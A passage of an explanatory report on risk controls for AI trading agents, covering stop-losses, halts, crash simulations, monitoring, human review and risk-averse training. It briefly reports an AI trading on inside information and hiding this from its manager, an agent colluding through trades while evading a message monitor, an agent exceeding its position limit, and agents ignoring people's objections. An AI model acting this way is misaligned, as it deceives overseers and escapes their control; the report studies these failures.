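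- **Drawdown halt and exposure cap:** The account falls to $800, and the halt begins while $300 is still in open contracts. If they all become worthless, the account falls to $500. The exposure cap limits the damage that the halt can't prevent.

Raven-Agent's software also rejects orders based on outdated market data. It sends orders that the exchange must fill immediately or cancel, so a halt leaves no orders waiting to be filled.

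In its small live test, with a bankroll of roughly $1,000, Raven-Agent had made $53.92 over 20 predictions and still had $251.01 in open positions. Wang and colleagues do not report that either the stop-loss or the drawdown halt ever took effect, so this profit is not evidence of how well either control works.

Their replay of past forecasts doesn't test the stops either, because every position stayed open until the event was decided or the study ended. It does support filtering and sizing the bets. Filtering out the weaker forecasts reduced the loss on flat $10 bets from 10.7% to 4.7%, and sizing the remaining 42 bets at a quarter of the Kelly amount turned that loss into a gain of 15.9%, with a wide margin of error from about 4% to 30%.

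### Six months of stops at Hygentra

The longest record of stops in use comes from Hygentra, a company that develops and sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,627 positions that four of its agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. Each agent used a different strategy, and they mostly traded cryptocurrency contracts. About 82% of the positions were simulated at live prices, and the rest involved real orders. For each position, the model chose a stop and a profit target within a human-designed framework, and separate software carried out the exits.

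The declared stops contained 97.5% of gross losses. This figure counts the part of each loss up to the stop as contained, so if a position with a 1% stop loses 1.5%, 1% counts as inside the stop and 0.5% as outside. A stricter measure is the share of losing trades that overshot their stop by more than 0.05 percentage points, which ranged from 2% to 12.5% depending on the agent. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount.

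These results show that the software usually closed positions near the chosen price. Because the model didn't carry out the exits, we can't tell whether it would have respected its own stop. The results are also weaker evidence about real trading than about simulated trading, where a sale can't push down the price.

Naja and colleagues also report that declared risk did not rise after losses, meaning that the agents placed their stops no further from the purchase price after one or two losses than after a win. But an agent that keeps a 1% stop and doubles its stake still doubles the money at risk. The records give no position size for about 89% of the trades, so they can't show whether the agents raised their stakes after losses.

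The finding that the agents did not trade more often after losses is weak for another reason. Naja and colleagues compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the share of trades that lost. If an agent holds one position at a time, it opens one trade after each loss and one after each win, so the two shares match however quickly it trades again after a loss. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the shares did not have to match exactly, but the time between a loss and the next trade would still be a better measure.

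The agents kept to their limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, an agent reached seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days. Hygentra set this limit through the prompt, which may explain how the agent could exceed it. That agent finished with the best results of the four, so its owner would have seen no sign of the problem in its profits.

The stops also did not protect an owner from a bad strategy. The momentum agent, which bet that recent price movements would continue, had the smallest typical loss at 0.89%. It still lost an average of 0.043% per trade over 1,507 trades. Naja and colleagues calculated that even if every loss had ended exactly at its stop, the agent would have lost 0.023% per trade. A drawdown halt is meant for this kind of slow decline, but without position sizes nobody can work out when one would have taken effect.

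### What happened when the stops were off

From 13 to 25 August, Hygentra's software could not carry out stop-losses or profit targets. Naja and colleagues describe this as an intentional configuration change, made while the company was moving to new infrastructure. Other processes, such as those that match the company's records to the exchange's, closed 30 positions during the outage.

The agents made money on the 30 positions. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days in that period. The trend-following agent's returns, added up over all its trades, came to 37.0 percentage points with the 30 positions included and 29.6 without them. By the same measure, the agent that bet on prices breaking out of their usual range gained 9.9 points with them and lost 4.7 without them.

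Thirty positions during one rally aren't enough to show that stops do harm, because a similar fall could have caused heavy losses. The records from this period are also less reliable than the rest, because when the software came back, it recorded overdue stops at their declared levels, which may make some losses look smaller than they were. The outage does show that a stop-loss is only as dependable as the program that carries it out. A safer design would block new positions whenever that program isn't running.

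Apart from those 13 days, Hygentra had no comparison group trading without limits, so we can't tell from its record how much the limits saved. A fair comparison would also need a group that simply invested less. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents that trade shares and found that adding four risk rules to the prompt reduced the maximum drawdown by 8.0 percentage points and the return by 7.5 points, mainly because the agents held less stock. A rule to keep 30% or 50% of the account in cash did as much, helping when the market fell in 2022 and hurting when it rebounded in 2020.

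### When a stop-loss makes a crash worse

So far, this section has covered whether a rule protects one account. If hundreds of agents follow the same rule, their orders can also move the price.

Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models trade. They gave each model a position of 300 shares and showed it 108 market situations, three times each. Price changes alone never led GPT-5.6 Luna to trade. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini-3.5-Flash also sometimes sold when the price fell, but it often bought more if it had just opened the position.

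They then simulated an hour of trading in a share with a true value of $100. The agents made decisions with the probabilities measured for one of the models. Each agent held 300 shares, decided once every four minutes, and if it chose to sell, sold all its shares in one order. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100, and bought more the further it fell. Partway through the hour, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which caused a crash about as deep as the one that briefly hit American markets in May 2010.

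Without agents, the price fell by 9.2% and recovered within minutes. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it fell by 17.3%, because the agents sold as the price dropped. The effect depended heavily on the model. The fall was 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents and no deeper than usual with Luna agents.

Wang and Saxena tested two controls outside the model. A market-shock halt blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A pair of hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. Neither control sold anything. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents in the large crash and in a smaller sell-off.

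| Agents and controls | Smaller sell-off | Large crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, market-shock halt | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, both controls | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In the large crash, either control alone removed the agents' effect. The pause that American exchanges already apply to shares in large companies was less effective. It halted trading twice per run on average, but the price still fell by 12.9%.

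Next, Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same threshold. They ran three kinds of shock 50 times with each of the three models, for a total of 450 runs. The price fell by more than half in 400 of them.

The cause is a chain reaction. The first agents to lose 3% sell, which pushes the price past other agents' thresholds, so they sell too. When the price is $97, the other traders in this market buy 240 shares a second, fewer than the 300 that a single agent sells. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares between them. Each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004, and by up to five times as much when the market is volatile, so selling all 120,000 at once would lower the price by at least $48 if nobody bought. The market-shock halt didn't help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The Luna agents also caused a collapse, although Luna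 never chose to sell because of a falling price.

A loss limit that halts the agent avoids this by keeping its shares off the market, but the owner still holds them. Wang and Saxena therefore also simulated bad news that permanently lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, the agents drove the price 10–11% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares. With both controls, the price settled at the new value. Owners whose agents were halted avoided selling at the bottom but still bore the 8% fall.

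These results are compatible with the finding that a fixed stop improved the exits of Barton and colleagues' agents. About 100 agents trading small accounts in a busy market can all sell without moving the price much, so a stop-loss mostly affects the account that uses it. A company that runs thousands of agents holding the same thinly traded share has more reason to halt them without selling, or at least to avoid giving them all the same threshold.

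### False halts and the limits of the simulation

The market-shock halt worked so well partly because it was very sensitive. It triggered when the price fell within a minute by three times its normal variation, which in this calm market is less than 25 cents on a $100 share. One agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so a few ordinary sales close together could trigger the halt.

In an hour with no shock, the halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could be unable to place orders for up to 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold to five times the normal variation cut the false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Together with the hard limits, the looser halt still kept the average deepest fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. An owner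 would have to find a similar balance for each market, because a threshold that suits a share with a steady price would constantly halt an agent that trades a volatile cryptocurrency.

The 17.3% figure reflects the simulation's conditions and is not a forecast. The simulated share was thinly traded, and a busier one would need more agents to produce the same effect. The agents were also unusually alike. When each agent followed its own timetable, with one to ten minutes between decisions, 400 of them deepened the large crash to 13.3%. A mixture of the three models deepened it to 12.8%. Faster decisions made the crash much deeper, at 35.9% when agents decided every minute.

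Wang and Saxena repeated the test under 15 sets of conditions. The agents deepened the large crash in all of them, and the two controls together always kept the fall within about one percentage point of what it would have been without agents. The benefit of the controls is therefore better supported than the exact size of the crash. However, every agent in the main tests had the same controls, while in a real market only some owners would have them.

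The simulation also left out borrowing. An agent that bought shares with its own money can stop trading and wait. If it borrowed to buy them, the broker or exchange may sell its position once the losses grow too large, even if the agent has halted. These forced sales could set off the same chain reaction as a stop-loss, so halting without selling protects agents with borrowed money much less unless a separate limit keeps their borrowing low.

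## What can continuous monitoring detect before the money is gone?

A halt responds to a loss or a price fall that has already happened. Continuous monitoring is meant to act earlier, by checking each decision for signs that a large loss is likely. The checks a monitor can make depend on who runs it.

| What the monitor checks | Who has access | How fast it works | What can happen on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
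| Orders, bet sizes and balances | The owner, the broker or exchange, and the company running the agent | A fraction of a second | Software shrinks or rejects the order, or halts the agent |
| The agent's written reasoning | Whoever runs the agent's software, if the model's provider reveals the reasoning | Usually seconds or more, because another model or a person has to read it | Software holds the order for review |
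| Activity inside the model | The model's developer, or anyone running an open model | While the model is writing the order | Software holds the order, if the alarm reaches it in time |

Most owners rent a model over the internet and can't see its internal activity. The company that runs the model can see it, but usually has no control over the owner's account. An alarm based on that activity would have to reach the owner before the order goes out.

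### Orders, balances and settings

A simple check compares the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how firms could oversee trading agents, gives the invented example of an agent that believes it owns 3,000 shares when the broker's statement shows 2,800. In one experiment covered by the survey, small changes to an agent's record of its portfolio led to extremely concentrated holdings and large drawdowns without triggering the risk controls. The same comparison could have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because the agent expected its wallet to hold one small purchase, but it held 53 million tokens. No study in the survey tests how many errors this check would catch.

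Trading data can also show which orders are dangerous, although an asset's volatility, the obvious warning sign, may be a poor one. In the leveraged fleet that Barton and colleagues followed, where most accounts were simulated, the sixth of positions in the most volatile assets contained about 46 of the 205 liquidations. That is 22%, not much better than the 17% expected from picking a sixth of the positions at random.

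The agents' settings predicted liquidation much better. An alarm on every trade by the trend-following agents at the highest frequency setting, which accounted for most of the liquidations, would have been right about 18% of the time. The alarm may be less accurate on new trades, because Barton and colleagues found the pattern in the same trades used to calculate that figure. Still, an owner knows the settings before the agent's first trade and could lower the permitted leverage then.

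### The agent's explanations

An agent's written reasoning might reveal a reckless plan before the agent places an order, but only if the reasoning matches what the agent does. A survey by Ren and colleagues describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and was given inside information. In most runs the model traded on it, and it rarely told its manager why. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models also make unreliable statements, including about their own confidence. In another study in the survey, every frontier model tested was overconfident about prediction-market questions, so an agent's claim to be 90% sure is not a good reason to monitor it less closely.

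*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) tested how a trading agent responds to requests to collude. When the request emphasised losses, the agent agreed but did not make the trades, so a monitor that reads only messages would have raised a false alarm. When the request emphasised blame, the agent made the trades without explicitly agreeing, and the same monitor would have missed the collusion. It therefore makes sense to check whether the agent's messages match its trades.

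### Warning signs before a drawdown

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* looks for a subtler sign in the agent's plans. Weicheng Xue built a testbed called TradeArena, in which language models managed a portfolio of an American share index, bitcoin and ether. The models made one decision a week over 52 weeks of past market data and wrote a plan each time. Software converted each plan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar plans had similar lists.

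The plans became more alike before drawdowns. Xue measured this with effective rank, a rough count of the independent ways a set of plans varies. Xue marked 80 failure points across eight runs and compared the four weeks before each with normal weeks. Effective rank was lower before the failure in 97.5% of cases with one embedding method and in 85% with another.

Several controls tested simpler explanations:

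- **Repetitive wording:** the models used about as wide a range of words before failures as at other times.
- **The embedding method:** a modern embedding model found the same narrowing in runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Noisy prices:** adding random errors of up to 20% to the prices did not remove the signal from a measure that combined plans with market data.
- **Written reasoning:** when the models gave only the share of the account they wanted in each asset, the narrowing persisted in GPT-5.5, was weaker in Claude Opus 4.7 and disappeared in Gemini.

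The last control suggests that much of the signal comes from what the agent writes, so an agent that explains less would be harder to monitor this way.

None of this shows that the signal would work as an alarm. With ten failure points per run, the four-week periods before them can cover 40 of the 52 weeks, so most of the year may count as "before a failure". These controls also don't repeat the measurement at randomly chosen weeks, which would show how often plans narrow when no failure is coming. Xue could mark the failures only afterwards, whereas a live monitor would have to detect the narrowing before the outcome was known.

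### Feeding risk reports back to the agent

A monitor can also report its findings to the agent. Software in TradeArena cuts or blocks orders that break its limits, and Xue tested whether telling the models about this changed their behaviour. True reports in the prompt listed how many of the model's recent orders the software had cut, blocked or rejected, along with trading costs and a longer summary of past problems. Placebo reports had the same layout but invented values, and the hidden condition had no reports.

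The table shows the total size of each model's target positions in the final quarter of the run, as a share of the account, and its largest drawdown over the whole run.

| Model | Wanted, true reports | Wanted, placebo | Wanted, hidden | Drawdown, true reports | Drawdown, placebo | Drawdown, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 97% | 97% | 31.7% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 89% | 101% | 34.4% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
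| Kimi K2.5 | 107% | 102% | 102% | 22.8% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 110% | 38.3% | 38.1% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 109% | 117% | 25.5% | 35.1% | 34.8% |

Four of the five models proposed smaller positions when they received true reports than when they received none. Most safeguards only limit what an agent can do, but these reports changed what the agent proposed. Part of the effect may come from reading any text about risk, since placebo reports also reduced the positions that three of the models proposed. For GLM-5, the placebo accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

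The evidence on losses is weaker. True reports reduced the largest drawdown for three models and increased it for two, and all 15 runs lost money. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and chance can make a large difference. In a second run with true reports, Gemini's drawdown was 27.1% instead of 34.4%, and its loss was 19.9% instead of 30.8%. The positions it proposed hardly changed, going from 61% to 64% of the account. The effect on the models' proposals therefore looks more dependable than the effect on their losses.

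Xue also gave three models false reports of severe problems while their accounts were in no special trouble. All three asked for positions that were smaller by 3.5% to 13.5% of the account. GPT-5.5 and Claude lost almost 9 percentage points more than with true reports, although a gap that size could be due to chance. The models evidently didn't check the reports against the other information they had. A monitor that often raises false alarms could therefore make an agent trade less needlessly, and one that wrongly reports that all is well might make it trade more.

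### Activity inside the model

Lee and colleagues tried to read risk directly from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The models played the slot machine, the investment game and a roulette-style wheel whose exact odds the prompt never gave. The method had four steps:

1. Record the numbers inside one layer of the model at the moment it chooses its bet.
2. Convert them into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.
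3. Remove the part of the betting behaviour that the balance and the round number can explain, and pick the 200 features that most closely track the rest.
4. Fit a linear predictor, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, and test it on games it has not seen.

The researchers scored the predictor with R², the share of the variation in behaviour that it explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Of the 18 combinations of model, game and betting indicator they tested, 17 scored below 0.3. For the share of the balance staked on the slot machine, R² was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.11 for LLaMA. For loss chasing, it was 0.06 for Gemma and 0.11 for LLaMA. Nearly all the scores were better than those obtained with shuffled labels, so the predictor detects a real signal, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

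The betting record alone did almost as well. For Gemma on the slot machine, the record gave an R² of 0.14, the internal features 0.17, and both together 0.20. When the team used a fuller record with 65 measurements, the features added 0.044 under one way of dividing the data and only 0.002 under another. An owner who can't see inside the model may therefore not be missing much, at least with this method. (The raw internal numbers added 0.059 either way, so converting them into features seems to lose some information.)

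The predictor also failed to transfer between games. The features that best predicted loss chasing on the slot machine did worse than chance on the wheel, and the best features from the wheel also failed on the slot machine, so each game needed its own predictor. This is a serious problem for a trading monitor, because nobody can collect examples from a market before it exists.

The team then tested whether changing the model's internal activity would change its bets. While the model was choosing, they added a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to its internal numbers. The direction that the feature-based predictor used had no clear effect on the bet. The researchers built another direction by taking the model's average activity when it bet boldly relative to its balance and subtracting the average when it bet cautiously. Adding this direction raised the bets. Removing it cut Gemma's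 average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

Suppressing a warning signal might therefore leave the gambling unchanged. But the contrast between predicting a bet and causing it is less sharp than Lee and colleagues' summary suggests. When they fitted a predictor of the same behaviour to Gemma's raw activity instead of the sparse features, steering along the predictor's direction did change the bets, though they did not compare it with random directions. The contrast may come from the sparse features rather than from any deep separation between the two.

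Developers of commercial models have other tools, such as a method from Anthropic that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer could learn more from these explanations than from a risk score, but someone would first have to show that they predict dangerous bets.

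### A test on 6,390 trades

Barton and colleagues tested internal signals on trades from the leveraged fleet. Of 6,390 entries, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation. The team fixed the question in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The trading model ran on a provider's servers, where they couldn't see its internal activity, so they ran the same text through a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and recorded its activity instead. The result can therefore show that a network detects risk from the text, but not that the trading model detected the danger in its own trade.

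The activity improved slightly on a prediction made from 25 ordinary measurements, raising the score from 0.115 to 0.130 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.03 and perfect prediction scores 1. The margin of error for the gain ran from almost zero to about twice the gain itself. If an owner could flag 10% of trades, the ordinary measurements would catch 57 of the 205 liquidations and the activity would catch 71 of them.

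The gain appeared only after the small model had processed the order. Its activity at three earlier points in the text added nothing. After the order, the activity also revealed the asset and direction of the agent's trade almost perfectly, so it may have largely reflected the order itself. Barton and colleagues conclude that no risk signal is available before the decision.

The test found no additional early warning in the network's activity, but ordinary information available before a trade did predict liquidation. Given one position that ended in liquidation and one that did not, a ranking based on that information placed the first as riskier about 78% of the time. A check on a written order can still save the money, because software can hold the order before it reaches the exchange. Barton and colleagues propose such a check but do not report using one.

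The improvement from 57 to 71 is also small compared with the 128 liquidations that the settings-based alarm would have caught by flagging about 11% of trades. The comparison gives that alarm an advantage, because the researchers found the pattern with hindsight, but it suggests trying the simpler alarm first.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the trades that will end in liquidation and 10% of those that won't. At a liquidation rate of 3.2%, most of its alarms are false. Out of 10,000 trades, 320 end in liquidation, and the monitor flags 256 of them. It also flags 968 of the 9,680 safe trades, so only 256 of its 1,224 alarms are correct, or about one in five.

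In general, if a share b of trades end badly, and the alarm catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

| Alarm | True alarms per 10,000 trades | False alarms | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 256 | 968 | 21% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 256 | 97 | 73% |
| The activity-based check on the fleet's orders | 111 | 889 | 11% |
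| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%, but only 1 trade in 1,000 ends badly | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few bad trades. Even an alarm that caught every liquidation but still flagged 10% of safe trades would be right only about a quarter of the time. The last row shows that the rarer the disaster, the more false alarms there are for each true one.

Whether one in five is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. Halving the leverage on a flagged trade costs little if the alarm is wrong. In this fleet it might have saved money even then, because the typical position lost money. An alarm that triggers selling everything, or locks a profitable agent out of the market for a day, needs to be more reliable.

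### What people can do with an alarm

The number of alarms matters as much as their accuracy. The leveraged fleet opened about 136 positions a day, so the first alarm in the table would go off about 17 times a day and be correct three or four of those times. One person could check all of these alarms. The earlier cryptocurrency tournament averaged about 14,000 transactions a day, and wrongly flagging 10% of them would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day, which would take almost 120 hours to check at five minutes each.

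There seems to be no good experiment on people supervising fast trading agents. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error. In some tasks an automatic check failed and exposed the error, while in others the check passed and the error stayed hidden.

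Participants fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the work is sound. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden errors, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that someone reviewing trades needs to understand trading more than AI.

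Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. An agent that trades every five minutes could make two more decisions while a reviewer carefully checked the first. The software should therefore hold a flagged order until someone approves it, and cancel it if nobody answers.

Participants readily noticed errors that the automatic check exposed, which supports using alarms. But their alertness may not have lasted. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this pattern holds, a reviewer who has just dismissed four false alarms may be poorly prepared when the fifth is real, although the numbers are small and the study did not test repeated false alarms.

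Having people review more cases is expensive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of cases and the other 39.2%. An owner therefore can't use an agent's accuracy alone to work out how many reviewers to hire.

Reviewers also need better evidence than the agent's own account. Ren and colleagues list five things needed to reconstruct a decision: the timestamped inputs, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute for these records, because in one test frontier models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

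Even a correct and timely alarm is useless if the person who receives it can't stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 42 incidents involving AI agents, and in 17 of them people tried to intervene but could not regain control. In some of those 17, the agent received the person's objection and carried on. Something had already gone wrong in all 42 cases, so they don't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail in general. The failures are still a good reason to connect the alarm to software that can block orders, instead of relying on a message asking the agent to stop.

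## Can training make an agent take less risk?

Limits, halts and alarms act on orders that the model has already proposed. Training could change the proposals if the score that guides it counts risk as well as profit. There are three main ways to build risk into the score, and a single bet shows how they differ. Suppose an agent has $100 and may bet any part of it on heads, at even money, for one flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An agent that maximises average profit bets the whole $100.

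### Three ways to count risk

The oldest method scores each result by its utility, meaning its value to the agent, instead of its dollar amount. A concave utility rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, so losing a dollar lowers it more than winning a dollar raises it. One example is the logarithm of wealth, which leads to the Kelly rule. With this utility, the best stake on the coin is the Kelly amount of $20, which makes the bet worth as much to the agent as having $102.03 for certain. A $50 stake is worth only $96.66, less than the $100 the agent already has, so it would decline the bet. A $100 stake has an expected utility of minus infinity, because the agent could end up with nothing.

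Another concave utility is u(w) = −e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how cautious the agent is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, following Pratt (1964), because whether the agent accepts a given bet doesn't depend on how much money it has. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the best stake on the coin is again about $20. But if the account held $10,000, the logarithmic agent would stake $2,000 while this one would still stake $20, so the right α depends on the size of the account.

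The second method uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard formula, from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000):

CVaR = minimum over v of { v + (1/p) × E[max(L − v, 0)] }

Here L is the loss (a gain is a negative loss), p is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, and E means the average. The v that minimizes the expression is the loss at which the worst outcomes begin.

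For a $10 stake on the coin and the worst half of outcomes, that v is −10, a gain of $10. The loss exceeds it by $20 in 40% of flips, or $8 on average, so CVaR is −10 + 8/0.5 = $6. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the worst half consists of the 40% of flips that lose $10 and another 10% that win $10. (A simpler definition, which *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses, averages every result at or below the cut-off. It works when results vary smoothly, but here the cut-off falls among the wins, so it would average all the flips.)

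Doubling the stake doubles the CVaR, so an agent that only minimised CVaR would never bet on the coin. Designers therefore put a ceiling on the CVaR or subtract it from the reward. A ceiling of $12 would allow a stake of $20.

The third method is the constrained decision problem, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit to Altman (1999). The designer chooses a cost to control as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy π that solves

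maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost and d is the bound. Let the cost be the amount lost, with a win counting as zero. A stake of s dollars then has an expected cost of 0.4s. If d is $10, the agent can stake up to $25, for an average profit of $5.

Training usually handles the bound by turning it into a penalty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives the combined score, called the Lagrangian:

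L = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each dollar of expected cost. Training repeatedly improves the policy at the current penalty, and more slowly raises the penalty until the policy meets the bound. In the coin example, a stake of s dollars scores 0.2s − λ(0.4s − 10). The best stake is $100 if λ is below 0.5 and nothing if λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 every stake scores the same, so the multiplier alone doesn't lead the agent to stake $25.

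### What a bound on the average leaves open

Two agents can meet the same bound with very different risks:

| Policy | Average profit | Average amount lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake $25 every time | $5 | $10 | 0% |
| Stake $100 a quarter of the time, otherwise nothing | $5 | $10 | 10% |

These policies are equivalent under the constraint, because it applies to the average over many runs. Even the first one loses $25, two and a half times the bound, in 40% of runs.

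A designer could instead set a penalty of 1 if the agent loses everything and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is then the probability of ruin, and limiting it to 1% rules out the second policy. But because the penalty applies only to total loss, the limit still allows the agent to stake $99 every time, which leaves it with $1 in 40% of runs. A company that runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of ruin, should also still expect about ten to be ruined.

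The same problem arises when engineers use CVaR to train language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves the average score of a model's worst responses. If the score measures how good an answer is, training on it does not directly protect against losing money. If the score is profit in a simulated market, the model can learn only from crashes that the simulator produces.

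The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it applies to each step or to the final result. Suppose an agent makes ten $10 bets on the coin. In the worst fifth of outcomes, each bet loses $10, so ten CVaR penalties add up to $100. But wins offset losses over a complete game, and in the worst fifth of games the agent loses about $23.50 on average. Penalizing each step can therefore make an agent much more cautious than its owner intended. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reports this pattern in simulated trading, where agents that applied the risk measure at every step were more conservative and, at the higher risk levels, earned less on average.

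The bound may not hold during training either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can break its constraints while the multiplier is still adjusting, and that this method is no substitute for a hard safety filter. In the coin example, training starts with stakes near $100 and lowers them only after the penalty on losses has risen. Achiam and colleagues designed their method to stay close to the bound throughout training. It makes small changes to the policy and checks the predicted cost of each one. They tested it on simulated robots. Their guarantee still applies to the average cost and allows the policy to exceed the bound by a margin. An agent that learns with real money therefore needs enforced limits from its first trade.

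### Teaching a language model how much risk to accept

Engineers can also train a language model on examples of the choices they want. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated pairs of gambles, used a utility function to pick one from each pair, and trained six small open models to make the same picks. With logarithmic utility as the target, the better of two training methods produced the intended choice in 85–92% of new pairs. The highest expected score was about 94%, because the researchers had built some randomness into the target choices. When the models had to choose among four gambles, they made the intended choice 73–79% of the time, and the highest expected score was 86%.

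Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help, but training had a lasting effect. The effect also appeared in answers to a questionnaire about everyday risks, mainly on the financial questions. However, the same method can just as easily make models take more risk. Models trained toward a risk-seeking utility made the intended choice 94–98% of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four newer open models toward constant absolute risk aversion, with α at 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this attitude values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it prefers $40 for certain. It would still take a 75% chance of $600 over $5 for certain.

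The researchers wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character. One copy of the model, the teacher, had this description in its prompt, while another, the student, did not. The student responded to open-ended situations, such as questions about personal finance, and training moved its word choices toward those the teacher would have made. After training, the student should behave like the character without the description in its prompt. Descriptions of the agent's character worked better than step-by-step rules.

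The results depended on the model family. Two Gemma models showed the character almost as well as their teachers did, while two Qwen models improved much less on the standard multiple-choice test. But on variations of the test, such as ones that hid the decision inside a larger task, the best Qwen students made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases. The same models trained directly on multiple-choice answers instead did so in 46–57% of cases. When asked to divide a budget freely rather than choose from a menu, models trained on the menu often put the entire budget into the gamble. A trading agent chooses amounts, so success on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that it will trade carefully.

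Three other findings matter for an agent that handles money:

- In the Gemma models, the training carried over only weakly to choices about money for another user, which is exactly what a customer's agent deals with.
- The larger Gemma model became too cautious, and refused favourable gambles near the point where it should have been indifferent.
- All four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could be a problem in an agent that invests for the long term.

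Training an agent to avoid risk doesn't make it honest, and too much caution can also lead to bad behaviour. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this kind of training mainly to stop AI systems with harmful goals from gambling on a takeover. It gives the example of an agent that must choose between a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly and a 99% chance of stealing $10. With α at 0.01 the agent chooses the honest work, but a more cautious agent would steal.

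Dhoot and colleagues report that earlier training on small gambles carried over only partly to much larger ones. Mikaelson and colleagues found that even without such training, frontier models' caution depended on the size of the sums, although two open models stayed close to indifferent to risk throughout. An owner should therefore test a trained agent with sums close to those it will manage.

All these tests show that training can change which gamble a model picks. Because they used separate decisions, they don't show whether the model would stop after a run of losses.

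### A proposal to treat gambling-like behaviour

*Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Du, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce overconfidence and loss chasing. Du modified three sizes of LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023. In training, errors counted 2.25 times as much as correct answers, and exercises taught the model to judge probabilities. Du also added a confidence estimate and a filter that discards draft answers above a risk limit, which drops after recent errors.

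The paper defines risk as a weighted sum of how likely an answer is to be false, how controversial it is and how uncertain it is, none of which involves money. In its example of avoiding loss chasing, a model that has made a mistake about history offers a well-known fact about the Great Wall of China instead of an obscure story about Napoleon. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it doesn't show what the model would do after losing a bet.

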